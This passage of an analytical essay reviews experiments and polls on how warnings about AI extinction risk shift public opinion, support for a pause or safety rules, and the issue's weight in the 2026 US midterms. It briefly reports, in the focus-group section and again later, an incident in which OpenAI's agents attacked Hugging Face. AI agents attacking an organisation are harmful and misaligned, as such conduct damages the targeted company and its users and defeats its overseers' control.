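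The counterarguments seem to have mattered more. In a first round with 40 people, each argument was followed by objections, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only 7 raised them. When AI Impacts removed the objections, more people raised their estimates than lowered them. The first round was very small and AI Impacts didn't randomly assign people to see the objections, but the gap was large. This suggests that the gains in the other studies depend partly on which side speaks last. At Harvard, Soares could answer every objection that Kestin raised.

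### Experts, executives and a real incident

The argument from expert opinion did worst in AI Impacts' poll. This surprised its researchers, because people who warn of extinction often cite experts. A reader of the results offered a good explanation, which is that the argument mentioned the experts' estimate of around 5%. Participants had started with a median of 11% and a mean of 24%, so the figure was reassuring to many of them.

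In July 2026, the research firm Engagious held focus groups in which liberals and conservatives used dials to register their reactions to a script about AI. According to its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the script cited warnings by the executives Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the next round, in August, the researchers replaced these warnings with the story of OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the attack, and many were horrified. Some conservatives in this round found catastrophe plausible, whereas some in July had dismissed it as fearmongering.

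Focus groups are small, and Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time. It added an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction, which might have made some sceptics more receptive, and replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanising. The effect therefore can't be attributed to the story of the attack alone. The story is still a plausible explanation, because a listener who distrusts Altman can discount his warning but would need another reason to dismiss an attack that took place.

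Concrete stories also did well in a larger study that Tabi Ward led for her honours thesis, summarised in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*. The 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, each read one short story about a harm from AI. Every story raised concern, and stories about a single victim raised it more than versions with statistics, apparently because readers found them more vivid. Most of the stories were about present harms such as deepfakes and biased facial recognition, but the most compelling was an invented account of someone harmed by a nerve agent that AI had designed. So a story about a future danger can work if it has a victim. A story about extinction could also focus on one victim, but readers would have to care about that death even though eight billion people were dying.

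### Frames in the news

Before ChatGPT, researchers mostly asked how news coverage affected support for AI in general. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 1,936 American adults from a probability panel in March 2020. It compared two frames that journalists often use for new technology. The "social progress" frame was a sentence about AI making people safer and solving problems. The "Pandora's box" frame was a sentence saying that AI brings dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". Participants read one of the sentences, both or neither.

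Average support for AI, on a scale from 0 to 4, was 2.59 after the hopeful sentence, 2.41 after the gloomy one, 2.55 after both and 2.50 after neither. Only the difference between hopeful and gloomy was statistically significant, and Bingaman and colleagues estimated it at 0.17 standard deviations, which is small. Mentioning the end of humanity therefore had no detectable effect compared with showing neither sentence.

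Some participants also saw pictures, which had no clear effect on their own but seemed to reinforce a matching sentence. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw film villains such as the Terminator with the gloomy sentence, and highest, at 2.70, among those who saw Siri and Alexa with the hopeful one. The highest and lowest of 16 combinations of text and picture would look far apart even by chance, but chance is a less likely explanation here because these were the two combinations one would have predicted.

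A single sentence exposes people to a warning only briefly. Hou and colleagues gave people several pages of warnings, partly because earlier work had suggested that texts about risk can change how people see AI. In one American experiment in May 2024, people read a mock news article of just over 400 words about either the benefits or the risks of AI, while a control group read only a definition. On a scale from 1 to 7, the article on risks lowered people's expectations of AI's effects on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life by 0.80 points, and the article on benefits raised them by 0.40. Support for federal regulation changed much less. It rose by 0.21 points after the article on risks and did not clearly change after the article on benefits.

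These are large effects for one article, but the comparison with the control group is flawed. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, a rule that could not apply to the controls, who had no article to read. The final groups contained 829 and 877 readers and 1,330 controls. If the three groups began at equal size, more than a third of the readers had dropped out, and those who remained were probably more patient than the controls. Comparing the two articles is safer because both groups faced the same rule, and they ended up 1.2 points apart.

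The article on risks was also mostly about everyday matters, such as surveillance and students who no longer learn to write, so we can't infer from its effect how 400 words about extinction would affect opinion.

### Comparing the effects

The studies used different scales, so the table shows each change as a share of the scale's full range.

| Message | Compared with | What changed | Change | Share of scale |
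|---|---|---|---|---|
| One "Pandora's box" sentence (Bingaman and colleagues) | No sentence | Support for AI | −0.09 | 2%, not significant |
| One short argument (AI Impacts) | Before reading | Chance of extinction or disempowerment | +1.3 points | 1% |
| Five headlines (Hoes and Gilardi, February) | No headlines | AI's capability to cause catastrophe | +0.28 | 7% |
| Article or video (Existential Risk Observatory) | Before reading or watching | Chance of extinction | +6.8 points | 7% |
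| An hour's event (Kestin and Soares) | Before the event | Chance of extinction or disempowerment | +6.4 points | 6% |
| Article on everyday risks (May 2024) | Definition only | Expected effects of AI | −0.80 | 13% |

Effects expressed as a share of the rating scale are only roughly comparable between studies. In the June experiment by Hoes and Gilardi, the same headlines moved ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 6% of the five-point scale but 3% of the ten-point scale. A twofold difference between studies could therefore come from the scale alone.

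Longer messages tend to change opinion more than a sentence or two, but the hour-long session at Harvard changed it no more than an article or a video did. This is probably because the audience was already familiar with the subject, since people who had heard only a little about it moved by 12 points. The article on everyday risks may have had the largest effect because people found it easier to believe. That would fit the Seismic message test, in which messages about extinction came last, but no experiment has compared articles of equal length on extinction and everyday harms using the same outcome measure.

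A change in the average can also come from a minority of people. At Harvard, a rise of 6 points came from a third of the audience moving up, most of them by one range, while most of the others gave the same answer. If a poll reports the share who see a "significant" risk, the effect on its result depends on how many people were close to that threshold beforehand, so a small average change can move many people across it or hardly any.

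### How long the effects last

None of these studies followed up with its participants weeks or months later. In 2021, Bingaman and colleagues suggested this for future research. The Existential Risk Observatory said it hadn't investigated how long the effect it found lasted, and cited earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted.

Studies of persuasion on other subjects suggest that less than half of the effect may last. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed political issues with a chatbot that tried to change their minds. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) followed up with 2,782 people between 5 and 10 months after a conversation, and found that AI's effect on their attitudes had shrunk to 14% of its original size. The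 effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

If the Observatory's 6.8 points faded at these rates, about 2.7 points would remain after a month and 1 point after most of a year. The fading seems to slow down. If an effect kept losing 60% of what was left every month, then after ten months

0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.0001

of it would remain, or a hundredth of one percent, and not 14%. The two results come from different studies with different people, but together they suggest that most of a change disappears quickly and a small part of it stays.

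The effect of warnings about AI could fade faster than this, because the conversations in *The Levers of Political Persuasion* lasted nine minutes on average and responded to what each person said, which should have a more lasting effect than five headlines. The effect could also last longer, because most people already have opinions on political issues and drift back to them, while someone who had never thought of AI as a cause of extinction has no old opinion to return to. News may also remind people of warnings they had forgotten. Someone who read one in early 2026 may have remembered it in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

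Measuring this would be expensive, because the number of people needed rises with the square of how much an effect shrinks. To detect 40% of an effect as reliably as the whole of it, researchers need

1 / 0.4² ≈ 6

times as many participants, and to detect 14% of it they need about 50 times as many. Some participants will also ignore the second invitation, and those who were bored or annoyed by the message may be the likeliest to do so. An experiment the size of the Zurich one in June, with 4,800 people in four groups, could probably still tell whether a quarter-point change had survived for a month if it had survived largely intact. It would struggle to distinguish a change that had shrunk to a tenth of a point from one that had vanished.

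## Support for a pause, a slowdown or safety rules

As of September 2026, the Politico poll had found that fewer than half of Americans wanted to pause AI development, while Quinnipiac's had found that more than three quarters wanted to stop or slow it. Pollsters can vary a policy question in many ways, by changing the action it names, the alternatives it offers and any downside it mentions.

### The proposed pause in 2023

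In April 2023, YouGov and Rethink Priorities both asked Americans about the pause that technology leaders had called for in an open letter. YouGov randomly assigned people to one of three wordings. Rethink Priorities wrote a fourth, which it considered more neutral.

| Pollster | Supporters mentioned | Critics mentioned | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | None | None | 57% |
| YouGov | More than 1,000 technology leaders | None | 61% |
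| YouGov | More than 1,000 technology leaders | Yes, briefly | 60% |
| Rethink Priorities | "Some" technology leaders | "Other technology leaders" | 51% |

(Rethink Priorities gives YouGov's lowest figure as 58%, probably because of rounding.)

Rethink Priorities left out the number of signatories so that respondents would feel less pressure to agree, and it gave the critics the same standing as the supporters. It also found more people without a view. In its poll 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know, while YouGov's version with critics left 19% who neither supported nor opposed the pause. That explains only part of the gap. Among people who took a side, support was

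60 / (60 + 21) ≈ 74% in YouGov's version with critics, and 51 / (51 + 25) ≈ 67% in Rethink Priorities' poll.

The 7-point gap barely exceeds its margin of error, which is just under 6 points. Support for one of YouGov's versions fell by 8 points within days with no change in wording, so a gap of this size between two polls is weak evidence of a framing effect. The neutral wording may still have lowered support, as Rethink Priorities suggests.

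Support for regulation varied more between polls. A Harris-MITRE poll in November 2022 estimated that 82% of Americans would support government regulation of AI. In January 2023, Monmouth University asked about a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines, and found 55% in favour and 41% against. Naming an agency may have put off people who support regulation but distrust federal agencies. However, when Rethink Priorities asked almost the same question as Monmouth three months later, 70% were in favour and 21% against. News about ChatGPT and the open letter may have changed opinion between the two polls, but they drew their samples from different sources, so we can't tell by how much.

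Democrats were more likely than other people to want the FDA-style agency, but Rethink Priorities found no such difference in support for the pause. The group suggests that some people may have imagined companies pausing voluntarily. If so, a Republican could support the pause but oppose the agency that would have to enforce it.

### A choice of two and a choice of four

Politico's pollsters asked in September 2026 whether AI development should pause or continue. According to Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 48% chose a pause, 31% wanted development to continue and 22% didn't know. Less than two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll gave people four options. According to elbalad.news' *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone could evaluate their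 safety, 47% wanted them to slow down, 14% wanted them to keep the current pace and 5% wanted them to speed up.

| | Politico, two options | Quinnipiac, four options |
|---|---|---|
| Pause, or stop until safety is evaluated | 48% | 30% |
| Slow down | Not offered | 47% |
| Continue, or keep the current pace or speed up | 31% | 19% |
| No answer | 22% | 4% |

The top row describes nearly the same policy in both polls, because stopping until a safety evaluation is a kind of pause. If opinion was also the same in both, the option to slow down drew 18 points from people who would otherwise have chosen a pause, 12 from those who would have chosen to continue and 18 from those who would have had no answer. The total of 48 matches the 47% who chose to slow down, allowing for rounding.

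The real movement was probably more complicated. Quinnipiac seems to have polled by telephone, and people may find it harder to say "don't know" to an interviewer than to click it. "Stop" may also sound more final than "pause", even with a condition attached. Only a split ballot could separate these effects from that of the middle option. The middle option very likely had some effect, though, because "slow down" suits almost anyone with mild doubts. It covers both someone who wants a month of extra testing and someone who wants to spread the next five years of progress over fifty.

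Quinnipiac's answers support two headlines that seem to conflict. The top two options add up to 77% who want to stop or slow AI, which Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) rounds to "nearly eight in 10". But 66% chose one of the bottom three options, all of which are something other than stopping. CBS News framed its own September poll the second way, reporting that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

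The majority was smaller when a poll asked about the present pace of AI without proposing any action. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% thought so in a poll AP-NORC ran from 24 to 28 September, almost the same days as Quinnipiac's. That is 13 points below Quinnipiac's 77%, well outside the margin of error of 4 to 5 points. One likely reason is that Quinnipiac linked slowing down to safety. Someone who thinks the pace is about right can still accept a delay for safety checks.

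In July 2023, 72% of voters already wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up, according to a YouGov poll for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, reported in Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. The Institute campaigns for a slower pace, and its question differed from Quinnipiac's, so the two polls can't be used to calculate a trend. But because support for a slowdown was already high in 2023, the alarming news of summer 2026 can't explain all of the 77%.

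Support for a pause also varies with politics. In the Politico poll, Harris voters favoured a pause by 58% to 28%. Trump voters favoured one by 44% to 40%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. That 22-point difference is larger than the 14-point difference between Harris and Trump voters in support for a pause.

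### Naming a cost

Quinnipiac found the highest support, with 86% in favor and 9% opposed, when it asked about requiring companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". A slowdown is a benefit to the 64% who think AI is developing too fast, so the clause tests willingness to accept a downside only among the minority who like the current pace or want a faster one.

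Other pollsters have asked people to weigh caution about AI against something they might value more. The examples below come from TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*, The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* and Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*.

| Poll | Cautious option | Alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | A careful, controlled approach | Moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI | 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans chose caution |
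| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | Using America's lead to prevent any country from building a powerful AI system | Building powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China | 50% to 23% |
| Axios Harris, 2025 | Getting AI right, even if progress is slower | Faster progress, despite mistakes | 77% to 23% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Careful development to manage risks to the US | Rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |

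The wording of the Axios Harris question strongly favors caution, since few people will say they prefer mistakes. The Fox News result is more informative. Its question mentioned competition with China, which President Trump and many executives use as an argument against a slowdown, and about four in five of the 1,001 registered voters still preferred caution. But the question also included a reason for caution, and "careful" is a more appealing word than "slow". The result might have been closer if voters had been asked to choose between slower development and staying ahead of China, with no mention of risk. None of these polls compared a random group that read about China with one that didn't, so we don't know how much the argument reduces support for a slowdown.

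The two results from June 2024, which come from the same poll of 1,040 people, suggest that support depends on how strict the cautious policy is. Three quarters of each party preferred a "careful controlled approach", which the Institute described as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use. Only half of voters wanted the United States to stop every country from building powerful AI, a policy that is closer to what MIRI and others who fear extinction are asking for and much harder to achieve. Daniel Colson, who runs the Institute, said that when his pollsters offer voters a "third path" between stopping AI and giving companies free rein, they overwhelmingly choose it. Advocates therefore have good reason to include that option if they want to show a large majority for guardrails, and to omit it if they want to show support for a halt.

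When pollsters ask about safety and competition with China in separate questions, respondents can support both. In Quinnipiac's poll, 81% put safety before innovation and 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China, so at least half must have said both. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly under half called competition with China "extremely" or "very" important, compared with about 80% for keeping AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Quinnipiac's 69% probably includes people who called it "somewhat" important, which could explain most of the difference between the two polls.

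A more demanding question would name a loss that respondents would feel themselves. A pollster could ask whether they would support safety tests that delayed a new cancer treatment by two years, or that reduced their pension fund by 5%. We know that most Americans prefer caution to speed, but without such a question we know little about what they would give up for caution.

### Whether fear of extinction predicts support

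In Rethink Priorities' April 2023 poll, people were more likely to support a pause if they expected AI to cause extinction within 50 years, worried about AI in daily life, or expected it to do more harm than good. Those who expected more good than harm were especially likely to oppose a pause. The link between expecting extinction and supporting an FDA-style regulator was weaker and not robust. A plausible reason is that people can want regulators to check AI for bias or fraud without having any view about extinction, but would find a pause too drastic a response to those problems.

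These are correlations, and a general dislike of AI could produce all of them. Older people were less likely to think AI might cause extinction, yet the oldest group seemed to be the most supportive of a pause. Women were also more supportive than men, although they were less inclined to believe AI would become more intelligent than people.

The 2026 polls don't break down policy support by fear of extinction, but their totals show that some people held one view without the other. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival and 86% supported safety standards, so at least 13% of the sample supported the standards without saying they were concerned. That is about half of the 27% who weren't concerned or had no opinion. In the Politico poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity and 48% wanted a pause, so at least 15% of the sample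 saw such a risk but didn't choose a pause.

People don't need to fear extinction to support safety standards, and campaigners can find a majority for standards without mentioning it. Fear matters more in a campaign for a pause, but it isn't enough, because campaigners would also have to persuade people that a pause would work and that other countries would join it.

### What politicians' statements do

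In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested whether politicians could turn worry into demands for action. Their experiment, run in October and early November 2024 with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, was about automation and jobs, not extinction.

Participants were randomly assigned to read one of three statements by fictitious politicians, or no statement. An optimistic politician promised higher productivity, new jobs and policies to promote AI. A pessimistic one warned of fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. A balanced one called the future uncertain and promised both to promote AI and to protect workers. Participants had to answer questions about the text correctly before continuing. They then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and whether they would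 sign one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the statements.

Among people who read none of the statements, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how each statement changed those shares, in percentage points.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
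| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |

In an experiment by Battiston and colleagues, a pessimistic statement about AI, the one most like a campaigner's warning, made more people want something done but didn't make more of them willing to sign a petition. It didn't significantly reduce their willingness to mobilise either. A balanced statement did, but nearly all of the drop was in support for a petition in favour of AI, which fell by 3.4 points. The paper's conclusion that "politicizing" AI reduces people's willingness to mobilise is therefore too broad.

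All three statements, including the optimistic one, raised support for regulation, redistribution and education slightly and by similar amounts, so the warning didn't produce a clear demand for particular policies. The clearest difference was over a tax on robots, which was more popular after the pessimistic statement than after the optimistic one. These results partly fit Menon and Zhang's finding that forecasts of automation didn't change policy preferences.

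The statements also tended to weaken people's existing opinions. The optimistic one reduced demand for intervention only among people who started out pessimistic, while the others raised concern about jobs mostly among optimists. Battiston and colleagues think this helps explain why parties had avoided the subject. A party gains little from a message that moderates its opponents' views without changing its supporters', especially when nobody knows which voters will gain or lose from AI.

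Two further results suggest that poll answers are hard to convert into political pressure. About 43% of all participants said they would sign a petition, but only around 3% did so when given a link at the end of the survey. When the researchers questioned 2,991 participants again about two months later, they found no remaining effect of the statements on policy preferences. Donald Trump's election and the collapse of the German government happened in between and might have hidden a small effect.

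### How much AI matters to voters

Broad support had produced little federal law by autumn 2026. The day before Quinnipiac published its 86% figure, Trump announced an agreement for AI companies to adopt safety measures voluntarily. Legislators can ignore such majorities partly because few people vote on the issue, though estimates of how few also depend on the question asked.

The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, collects several results from the November 2026 midterms in *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*. Mills (2026) reports another, from the Republican polling firm Cygnal, in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) gives the longest list of issues.

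| Poll | What voters said about AI | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, October | AI and data centers are the most important issue | Under 1% |
| Cygnal, after the election | AI drove their vote | 1% |
| Pew, published October | AI is very important to their vote | 44%, 11th of 16 issues |
| Exit polls in Mississippi, Ohio and Texas | AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor | 53%, 55% and 57% |

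About 1% of people pick AI when a poll makes them choose one issue, but around half rate it highly when they can rate each issue separately. This is how Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) could report that a majority of voters called data centers a top issue, while Mills reported that AI barely drove votes. People rate many issues highly. In Pew's poll, the average voter called about eight of the 16 issues very important, which works out to an average of 51% per issue. AI got 44%, and the economy got 84%.

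A Gallup poll from the same month used a stricter rating. The economy, health care and the war in Iran led its list, as Saad (2026) reports in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*. AI and data centers came 10th of 11, ahead of only climate change. According to UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections*, 29% of the 1,057 registered voters called climate change extremely important and about 40% said so of immigration. The share for AI and data centers must therefore be between 29% and about 40%.

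Asking voters to name one issue is too strict a test of whether AI affects their vote. A voter who chooses "the economy" may be thinking of a job that AI could take, and an issue ranked fifth can still decide between two otherwise equally appealing candidates. But the ratings are too lenient, since people can say that AI was a major factor and vote exactly as they would have anyway. Battiston and colleagues cite earlier research in which candidates who promised to protect workers gained less support when the threat was automation or AI than when it was offshoring.

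### No clear owner among the parties

Voters who care about AI safety also need a party to vote for. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% said neither party could do a good job. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), published on 29 September, gives the Democrats a much larger lead on AI, 42% to 29%. Quinnipiac's interviewers asked which party would do better and recorded "no difference" only when people volunteered it, which 13% did. AP-NORC questioned all adults and Quinnipiac only registered voters, but the "neither" answer is probably the main reason the Democrats led by only 2 points in the AP-NORC poll, compared with 13 in Quinnipiac's. Many people who name the Democrats when asked to choose apparently don't trust them much on AI.

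Voters in Quinnipiac's poll were also more likely to have no opinion on AI (16%) than on health care, immigration or the other four issues (4% to 6%).

According to the same poll's headline, 71% of voters prefer candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. A candidate who supports them should expect to gain far less than 71% of the vote from doing so, because people can prefer her position on AI and still vote against her over abortion or taxes.

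### Data centers at the ballot box

When voters could decide on data centers directly, they almost always sided against them, even though the issue was a low priority for most voters. Mills counts 41 local ballot contests in November 2026, and the side opposing development won 40. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped to build them. A voter who cared mostly about the cost of living could choose a senator on that basis and still vote against a data center on the same ballot.

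These results don't measure national opinion, because people put such questions on local ballots in places where feelings are strong. Cato reports that 21 of the successful restrictions were in Ohio. Pew provides better evidence of wide opposition. It found that 61% of voters dislike leaders who support building data centers nearby, while 8% like them.

Opposition to data centers is also poor evidence of fear of AI. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* describes an August 2026 survey of 1,000 American adults, in which 65% opposed building data centers in their communities. When the researchers asked for reasons, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed broad distrust of AI or the industry. A tax on water use would satisfy some of these opponents without reducing the risk of losing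 control of AI.

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and the same researchers argue that data centers helped them. Opponents of data centers were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers took party, ideology and demographics into account. This is some evidence for their argument, but Trump had championed data centers, so people who had turned against him for other reasons may then have turned against data centers too. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports that an exit poll released by Climate Power, an environmental group with an interest in the subject, gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among battleground voters. Voters may therefore come to trust the Democrats more on data centers without trusting them more on AI safety.

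### Reading a majority as a campaigner or legislator

A legislator can reasonably infer from Quinnipiac's 86% to 9% that voting for independent safety standards is unlikely to anger many constituents. She can't infer that it will win her many votes. Suppose that 1% of supporters would change their vote over the issue, while the 9% who oppose standards include people whose jobs or investments depend on AI, and 10% of them would. She would gain

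86 × 0.01 = 0.86 points and lose 9 × 0.10 = 0.9 points.

A majority of nearly ten to one would not help her. These rates are invented, but they show why she would want to know how strongly each side feels and how large it is. She would also have to consider money. Mills reports that Leading the Future, a political network whose backers include OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, launched with about $100 million and that its affiliates supported candidates from both parties.

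People who support AI rules can split into small groups when they have to choose an institution to oversee AI, even if many of them would accept any of the options. When Fox News asked voters who should oversee AI, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president, while about a tenth wanted no regulation. But when Rethink Priorities asked only about a federal agency in 2023, 70% of Americans supported it.

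Quinnipiac's 77% is a poor basis for campaigners to demand a halt, because only 30% chose a halt when they could choose a slowdown instead. It does suggest that most of the public would initially support a campaign for delays tied to safety testing. The data center votes also suggest that campaigners do better when they can put a single, concrete question to voters. Towns can refuse to host a data center, but rules for the most powerful AI systems are harder to put on a local ballot because a town can't inspect a model trained elsewhere. Federal rules would have to pass a Congress whose members voters chose mainly for other reasons, and overcome the president's opposition.
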